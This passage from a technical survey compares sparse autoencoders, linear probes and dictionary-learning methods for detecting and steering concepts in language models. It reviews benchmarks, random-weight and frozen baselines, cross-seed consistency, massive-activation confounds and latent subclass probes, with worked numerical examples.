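In both of these studies, people chose the concepts, and the dictionary may have had no latent for some of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) seems to have given SAEs a more favourable test, because it took its concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept. The training set had 144 examples per concept, and the test set of about 72 included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

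AxBench also measures steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. A language model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them gets a score of 0.

| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
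|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, which uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering.

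The SAE's AUC of 0.695 partly reflects the quality of the labels. If a label describes its latent badly, the latent is tested on a concept it never responded to. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent instead, AUC rose to 0.917. This closes about 90% of the gap to the linear probe, so most of the gap came from using the wrong latent for the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

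The word-count classifier uses nothing from inside the model, yet it scores within 0.03 of the best method, probably because texts written by a language model to express a concept tend to use predictable words. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about what Gemma represents, even though the comparison between methods is fair.

AUC also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice, where most concepts are rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1% of all examples were positive. At the earlier of the two layers in the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear probe and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the latent whose label supplied the concept.

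A direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but did worse than SAE latents at steering, and choosing latents for their detection accuracy did not improve steering. One likely reason is that a probe gives most weight to the coordinates that separate the classes most reliably. In the earlier Fisher's discriminant example, the classes differed equally in both coordinates, but the best direction for separating them was (0.25, 4). Adding that direction to an activation would change the second coordinate 16 times as much as the first, so it would not move the activation towards a typical positive example.

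Detection may not require a trained direction. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) detected concepts using only the sign of each coordinate of the residual stream. They started with 50 example words for a concept and found the coordinates whose signs best distinguished these words from the rest of the vocabulary. To score a new token, they counted how many of those coordinates had the expected sign. In running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96 across four models. This method doesn't fit any weights, but it still uses labels, as a probe does, because someone has to supply the example words.

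### A contest with known features

If an SAE scores poorly on a real model, the dictionary could be bad, or the model might not represent the concept as a single feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) removed this ambiguity in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, so the assumption behind SAEs holds exactly.

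The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect dictionaries for real language models to have fewer latents than the models have features.

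They matched each latent with the feature whose direction was closest to its own, then measured how well the latent's firing predicted whether that feature was active. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The gap between probes and SAEs is therefore not specific to language models.

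The comparison somewhat favors the probes. They had labels for exactly what they had to detect, while each latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. That threshold matters because SAEs with a higher L0 found more of the true occurrences but also produced more false positives. The shortage of latents also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, since an SAE can reduce its squared error by using one latent for a mixture of features that often occur together.

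Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations better than any other design but were poor at identifying the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and identified the features even less well. They apparently lowered their error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

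### Linearly encoded, but not linearly readable

Despite these results, Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a linear probe is not always enough to detect a known concept. They say researchers often confuse two claims: that activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. The first can be true without the second if there are more features than dimensions.

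The three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show how. Suppose the concept is "feature 1 is present", and consider four activations:

- feature 1 alone at strength 1: d₁ = (1, 0)
- feature 1 at strength 0.2 with feature 2 at strength 1: 0.2d₁ + d₂ = (−0.3, 0.87)
- feature 1 at strength 0.2 with feature 3 at strength 1: 0.2d₁ + d₃ = (−0.3, −0.87)
- no feature present: (0, 0)

The concept is present in the first three activations, which form a triangle around the fourth. No straight line can have all three corners on one side and the point inside on the other. The algebra gives the same result. Because the three directions add up to zero,

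(3/13)d₁ + (5/13)(0.2d₁ + d₂) + (5/13)(0.2d₁ + d₃) = 0,

and the weights 3/13, 5/13 and 5/13 add up to 1. A linear probe's output at zero is therefore the same weighted average of its outputs at the three corners. If it correctly gives a positive output at all three, it must also give one at zero, where the concept is absent.

Knowing the strengths would make the task trivial. Feature 1 has strengths of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 in the four cases, so a threshold of 0.1 separates the first three from the last. The task is hard only because three features share two dimensions.

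Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove the general rule for a single ReLU latent, which has a flat boundary like a linear probe's. Put simply, the latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the positive examples doesn't touch the one around the negatives. Requiring several latents to fire together does not help in this example, because the zero activation lies inside the region around the positives.

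An SAE can also lose the information altogether. The simple encoder from the earlier example, which uses the same three directions, produces latents of (0, 0.9, 0) for both 0.2d₁ + d₂ and 0.9d₂, although feature 1 is present only in the first. No classifier trained on those latents could distinguish the two cases, however many labels it had. A search for the sparsest nonnegative strengths gets both right, recovering (0.2, 1, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0). A nonlinear probe on the activations could also learn the triangle's boundary from labelled examples.

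### How much this matters in high dimensions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) examines the same distinction for large numbers of features. If n is the number of features and k the largest number active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly

k ln(n/k)

dimensions to recover them, while reading them all with one linear map needs roughly

(k²/ln k) ln(n/k).

Both formulas omit constant factors. For a million features with 100 active, they give the earlier figures of about 920 and 20,000 dimensions, one below and one above the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model. By the linear formula, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only about 38 active features. But the same work proves that, for a fixed k, the number of features a linear map can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore limits how many features can be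 active together more than it limits the total number of features.

The linear formula applies when every feature must be readable in every combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) studies a weaker requirement, that readings be accurate with high probability for a given set of active features. A rough calculation shows how much easier this requirement is to meet.

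Suppose the million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active at strength 1. A simple probe for one feature takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Each of the other active features adds interference with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so 100 of them together add interference with a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. The correct reading is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. A threshold of ½ is 3.2 standard deviations from either value, so the probe makes a mistake about once in 1,500 inputs.

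That error rate is excellent for a concept that is present half the time, but very poor for reading all million features at once, because about 700 absent features would appear to be present, compared with 100 that really were. Weak features are a problem even for a single probe, because at a strength of 0.2 the feature's signal is hardly larger than the typical interference.

SynthSAEBench is consistent with this account. For its 16,384 features, with about 34 active, the two formulas give roughly 210 and 2,000 dimensions, and the benchmark has 768. Linear probes still reached an F1 of 0.974, probably in part because the strengths of active features average between 4 and 5 and usually vary little, so cases like the weak feature in the triangle are rare.

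Barin-Pacela and colleagues made their own simulations harder in this respect. Feature strengths were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the probe had to classify whether each one was above 0.5, so borderline cases were common. They also tested new combinations of features. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A classifier can then do well in training by using feature 2 as a sign of feature 1, but this shortcut fails when the pairings change.

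On new combinations of up to 500 features, a classifier that used feature strengths inferred by classical dictionary learning was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. When the strengths were inferred from the true feature directions, accuracy was about 97% regardless of the number of features. With thousands of features, classical dictionary learning found poor directions, and its classifier was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations. The simulations support the claim that linear probes can miss features that are recoverable in principle, but also show that existing dictionary learning methods do not reliably recover them.

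### Do better dictionaries detect more?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tried classical dictionary learning on two real language models, using eight text-classification datasets. They trained a logistic regression on the strengths of all the dictionary entries, not just the best few, so the experiment tests whether a dictionary makes the information easier to use, not whether individual entries match the concepts.

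| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, accuracy (%) | Gemma-2-2B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Strengths from classical dictionary learning | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. But its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on each model, and repeated runs on Pythia-70M vary by about that much. The test examples also came from the same collections as the training examples. No public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts from training, so the failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues predict for linear probes has not been tested on real language.

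*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for learning good directions for large numbers of features. During training, the method solves for the feature strengths in each activation separately. It then readjusts the nonzero strengths without the sparsity penalty, which removes shrinkage. It also discourages dictionary entries that are active together from having nearly the same direction. In simulations with up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, it recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly, including in settings where SAEs failed.

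In their experiments, replacing an SAE's encoder with a separate search for each activation helped only when the SAE's dictionary was already good. With 3,072 features, a ReLU SAE learned nearly correct directions, and the search raised the average correlation between estimated and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 9,216 features, a TopK SAE's directions were mostly wrong, and the correlation stayed at 0.05.

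Near-perfect recovery in simulations did not lead to better detection in language models. Choi and colleagues ran sparse probes on the same 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. Their method had an average AUC of 0.78 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on GPT-2 small with the best five dictionary entries, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs on each model. Their simulated features occurred independently of one another, whereas those in SynthSAEBench were correlated and arranged in hierarchies, as the features of real models may well be. They used very small language models because comparing several methods across dictionary widths, sparsity levels and random seeds takes a lot of computation, and they have not yet tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

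## Checking discovered features against random baselines and repeated runs

A probe or a dictionary can score well because of the method or the text, even if the network has learned nothing relevant. The standard controls for probes are training the probe on random labels, which measures selectivity, and probing a network with random weights. The random network also works as a control for dictionaries. A dictionary has no labels to randomise, but a researcher can fix part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values and see whether its scores fall.

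Repeated runs matter more for SAE dictionaries than for logistic regression probes, because an SAE's loss has many local minima and the random starting weights affect which one training reaches. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same examples gives the same direction. Researchers use artificial activations, as in SynthSAEBench, to check a dictionary against known features.

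### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match these numbers, then compared each feature's direction with that of the closest latent.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

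In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not distinguish TopK, which recovered 43% of the features, from the other three, which recovered only 7–9%.

Nearly all the features the SAEs found were common ones, because squared error gives little weight to rare features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE can miss more than half of the features with almost no increase in squared error.

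This was a hard test because 20 active features shared only 100 dimensions. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions and 60 active features. TopK directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 features, but the average fell to 0.18 with 12,288 features. The ranking of designs is also uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues found TopK best and Matryoshka worst on SynthSAEBench, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. The two studies used different training settings and measured recovery differently.

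### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped SAEs:

- **Frozen Decoder:** every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns when to use it.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the pattern that each latent responds to stays random. Training adjusts only the latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder.
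- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned the right features, an ordinary SAE should beat all three handicapped SAEs by a wide margin. In the main comparison, the best handicapped SAE scored almost as well as the ordinary one on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

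The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with their values for another, such as "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

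| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches it in probing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder nearly matches it in editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

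The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

and still satisfy the limit. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whatever feature it needs. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That makes an exact match very unlikely but still allows a partial one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

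They chose this design because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. Explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, so we can conclude very little from how close the two scores are.

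A near-tie means that an SAE can get a high score without learning the network's feature directions, but it doesn't show that a trained SAE's directions are no better than random ones. The handicapped SAEs still take a trained network's activations as input, and with 73,728 latents, some will line up with sentiment or topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

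### Can the benchmarks rank dictionaries?

Another possible reason for a near-tie is a noisy test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the suite that Korznikov and colleagues used for probing and editing. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

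3.93 × s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so the difference has to be at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although those scores are averages over three runs. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, which lowers the minimum difference to 0.004.

Two other tests in the suite have worse problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher switches off the latents associated with one class and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. With 500 latents switched off, scores on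 both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

Chanin also checked the scores against known true features, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations. With 500 latents switched off, spurious correlation removal scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true features. With the standard setting of ten latents, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary made from the true features. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the same setting had almost no correlation with the truth.

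Sparse probing ranked the SAEs much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the dictionary could represent. But it stops distinguishing between SAEs well before they are perfect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting a single feature, even though their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

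Researchers usually want to compare similar designs, which is even harder. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, including the original single-latent probing test, a different version scored best with each seed. A small improvement in one training run is therefore poor evidence that a new design is better.

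### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The structure in a dictionary may come from the network's training or from the text, and even a precise benchmark can't distinguish the two. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings and others had random ones. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, which removes any consistent link between a token and its embedding.

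A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and tested them by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results, so the weakness in how fuzzing marks tokens does not explain the overlap. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

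The examples suggest why random networks do so well. One latent from an untrained network fires on the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. A latent that fires on a word regardless of its meaning is easy to describe, and its firing is easy to predict.

A random layer can preserve this kind of structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions and the layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is

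Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₙ(Wdₙ).

The directions change but their strengths do not, so the sum is exactly as sparse as before. A real transformer layer is also nonlinear, but in small experiments random MLPs seemed to preserve or even increase this sparsity. An SAE can therefore recover word identities from an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes recovered parts of speech from one.

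Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t in its strongest examples, and then the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents an abstract property, because the negative control's latents also had high entropy but no label described them well. The trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

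Heap and colleagues' results mean that a dictionary's average label score is weak evidence about what a network has learned unless the researcher also reports the score for a random network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

### Matching latents between runs

Two training runs of the same SAE produce latents in different orders, so researchers have to match the latents before comparing the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

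Suppose each run has two latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Run A, latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing the two most similar latents first gives a similarity of 0.90 but leaves a pair with a similarity of 0.10, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead selects the pairs with similarities of 0.80 and 0.85, for a total of 1.65.

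Paulo and Belrose matched latents between SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents, although they were trained on the same data in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

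Some of these unmatched latents seem meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on detection, but its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent's absence from one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the feature.

Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average. Overlap increased with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs. In earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, more than 90% of latents appeared in both runs.

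Similar latents in two published SAEs may not be independent evidence. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. If directions stay close to their starting values, two of these SAEs can match partly because they share a seed.

Disagreement between individual latents can also hide agreement about the space they cover. Suppose one run describes a four-dimensional space with the four coordinate axes, and another uses

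(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

The two runs' directions span the same space, but each direction from one run has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with each direction from the other, so none would count as shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real dictionaries. Latents that did not recur individually were concentrated in reproducible subspaces. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled distinct latents from several runs to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much variance.

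### When one direction dominates

In some models, however, the latents that appear most important are the least likely to recur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces this to a few enormous values that early layers write at certain token positions. These values attract attention from other positions and can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Because of their size, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied.

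This makes explained variance misleading. Suppose the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. Then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

If one dominant direction accounts for 99% of the total variance and an SAE leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained, the SAE misses 20% of the variance outside that direction. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

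Importance rankings also go wrong. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they switch each one off. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. (A match here requires only a similar decoder direction, so these rates are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.)

A two-dimensional example shows what happens. Let the activation be (12, 0), with the first coordinate along the dominant direction. One latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 12 can rebuild it, but so can two latents with strength 10:

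10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0).

The two latents' second coordinates cancel. In thousands of dimensions, the second coordinate could stand for any direction at right angles to the first, so each run can use a different pair of latents. Switching off the first latent changes the reconstruction to (6, −8), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the activation was zero. The latent seems important because removing it breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

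TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not discourage such pairs when there are latents to spare. An L1 penalty does, because it penalizes the sum of the strengths, which is 20 for the pair and 12 for the single latent. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no effect on sparsity or reconstruction.

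Another remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the matching rate of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which raised the rate to 77.5–96%.

Not every dictionary has this problem. The two Gemma 2 models already had matching rates of 87% and 92% for their top latents, and some published SAEs avoid the distortion by normalising activations first. Removing the dominant direction did little to raise the matching rate across the whole dictionary, where between 44% and 68% of latents had a match, so most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes.

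### More consistent dictionaries from sparse coding

The encoder is one suspected cause of differences between runs. If it computes the wrong feature strengths during training, the dictionary learns from those errors, and different runs may settle on different directions. Choi and colleagues compared six SAE designs with their own method, which searches for the strengths instead of using an encoder. They trained each method with three seeds on two image models and two small language models.

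The average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average for the SAEs but only 1.9% higher than the best SAE design. The average correlation between strengths from different runs was 0.78, or 13.3% higher than the best SAE design's. The search makes training slower.

In simulations with known features, methods that gave more consistent results across runs also tended to give more accurate ones. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.90 for feature directions and 0.99 for feature strengths, so consistency is a useful check on real models. But a consistent method can still be inaccurate. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same answer every time but cannot match overlapping features.

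A dictionary can also be consistent because many of its entries are near-duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar directions, their method's consistency on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 dictionary entries were near-duplicates.

### A checklist of controls

Researchers can rerun a benchmark, or measure variance outside the dominant direction, without training anything new. Running a second seed or a frozen baseline takes about as much computation as training the original SAE. Which of these controls a project needs depends on what it claims.

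| Control | What a failure implies |
|---|---|
| Refit a probe on random labels | If accuracy stays high, the probe can memorise, and its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. |
| Freeze part of the SAE at random values | If scores barely change, the test does not show that the SAE learned the right directions. A test with more room between good and bad dictionaries may still do so. |
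| Fit the probe or SAE to a network with random weights | If scores are similar, they may reflect the text or the architecture. The claim needs evidence that goes beyond word identity. |
| Train the SAE design on artificial activations with known features | If it misses them, good reconstruction on a real model is no reason to trust its latents. Success does not guarantee that it will work on a real model. |
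| Train again from a different seed | If a latent has no match, it may be one of several ways to describe the same subspace. A claim about that particular latent is unsafe. |
| Measure reconstruction and importance without the dominant direction | If the results change sharply, massive activations were behind the original score or ranking. |
| Rerun the benchmark on the same SAE | If the scores vary as much as the gap between two designs, the benchmark cannot say which is better. |

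## Dividing a coarse label into finer distinctions

A probe that passes all these controls may still show only that a network's activations separate examples labelled "yes" from those labelled "no". If the label is "is a named entity", a good score doesn't show whether the network represents people, companies and dates as distinct categories. A researcher could label each category and train more probes, but the researcher would still be choosing the categories. Discovery methods can show which finer distinctions stand out in the activations, which may differ from those in an annotation manual.

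### Subclasses from a yes-or-no label

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, got subclasses out of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels. They called the method latent subclass learning, where "latent" only means hidden. The probe has N weight vectors for one concept instead of a single one. Each computes a score Wᵢ·x, and the probability that the concept is present is

P = S / (1 + S), with S = exp(W₁·x) + exp(W₂·x) + … + exp(W_N·x).

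With one weight vector (N = 1), this is logistic regression. With more, one high score is enough to make P high, so different vectors can come to detect different kinds of positive example. The vector with the highest score determines the example's subclass.

Suppose three weight vectors have scores of 2, −1 and 0. Then S ≈ 7.39 + 0.37 + 1 = 8.76 and P ≈ 8.76/9.76 ≈ 0.90, so the probe classifies the example as positive and assigns it to subclass 1. Dividing each term by S gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three subclasses.

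Nothing so far prevents the probe from putting every positive example in the same subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss, both based on the entropy H of the subclass probabilities:

batch term = log N − H(average probabilities across a batch)

example term = average of H(probabilities for one example)

The batch term is lowest when the batch is spread evenly across all subclasses, and the example term is lowest when each example clearly belongs to one subclass. When N = 2 and every example goes to subclass 1 with certainty, the example term is 0 but the batch term is log 2, or about 0.69. If every example is instead split evenly between the two subclasses, the batch term is 0 and the example term is log 2. Both terms are 0 only when half the examples go to each subclass with certainty.

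The table shows the effect on BERT-large, with 32 subclasses available. The probe had to distinguish named entities from other noun phrases. F1 measures how well the subclasses agree with the categories that human annotators assigned to the entities. The effective number of subclasses is the exponential of their entropy, so a few tiny subclasses hardly raise it.

| Probe | Agreement with human categories (F1) | Effective number of subclasses | Yes-or-no accuracy |
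|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the human categories | 0.87 | 8.6 | 0.94 |
| Subclasses, neither term | 0.41 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Subclasses, batch term only | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Subclasses, example term only | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Subclasses, both terms | 0.48 | 7.0 | 0.88 |

Putting every entity in one subclass scores 0.23, so the full method covers about 40% of the distance between that baseline and the supervised probe. The method also makes the probe worse at its original yes-or-no task.

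### Where the subclasses and the annotators disagree

In the final runs, ELMo and BERT-large both reached an F1 of 0.50, but they matched different categories. ELMo's subclasses isolated people (F1 of 0.81, against 0.48 for BERT). BERT's subclasses grouped people with places and nationalities but isolated dates (0.70, against 0.38 for ELMo). Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokeniser may be partly responsible, because it breaks rare words such as surnames into pieces.

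In both models, numbers up to about seven formed a group with ordinals such as "first", separate from larger numbers. The annotators had instead separated cardinals from ordinals, with no category for small numbers, so a probe trained on their labels could not have revealed this grouping.

The subclasses were also finer than the human categories for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. The effective number of categories was 8.7 for the annotators' labels, 22.4 for ELMo's subclasses and 18.7 for BERT's. BERT's subclasses split the main role, usually the doer of an action, so finely that recall for it was only 0.17. This may reflect real differences in meaning, because the numbered roles in the annotation scheme mean different things for different verbs. It may also reflect surface patterns such as a phrase's position relative to the verb.

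The supervised probe's 0.87 shows that BERT's activations do separate people from places, so a low F1 does not mean that the network lacks the human categories. The subclasses show which distinctions are prominent enough to emerge without labels for them. A match with a familiar category is strong evidence that the network represents it, but a missing category is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the method can easily overlook structure that is there.

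The method also influences the subclasses. In preliminary runs, Michael and colleagues chose the weights of the entropy terms by how well the subclasses agreed with the human categories, so those categories slightly influenced the result. The batch term favours subclasses of equal size, so it may split a common category and merge rare ones regardless of how the network represents them.

### What the parts of a dictionary add

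A dictionary doesn't even need the yes-or-no label. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier finds only the one coarse feature that best separates two classes, while a dictionary's latents let a researcher find several independent features of differing importance.

A latent can be narrower than its label. The "living room" latent failed on French sentences, and when GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English than on any of the translations. Gemma may still have a feature for living rooms in any language that the dictionary missed or divided.

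A dictionary can also help show how widely a network spreads a distinction over its features. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) studied pairs of words in which the second is more general than the first (dog, animal) or more specific (dog, beagle). Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B recognised both relations, with best accuracies of 75% and 84%. For each relation, Diera and Scherp then took the 256 of 32,768 latents with the largest probe weights.

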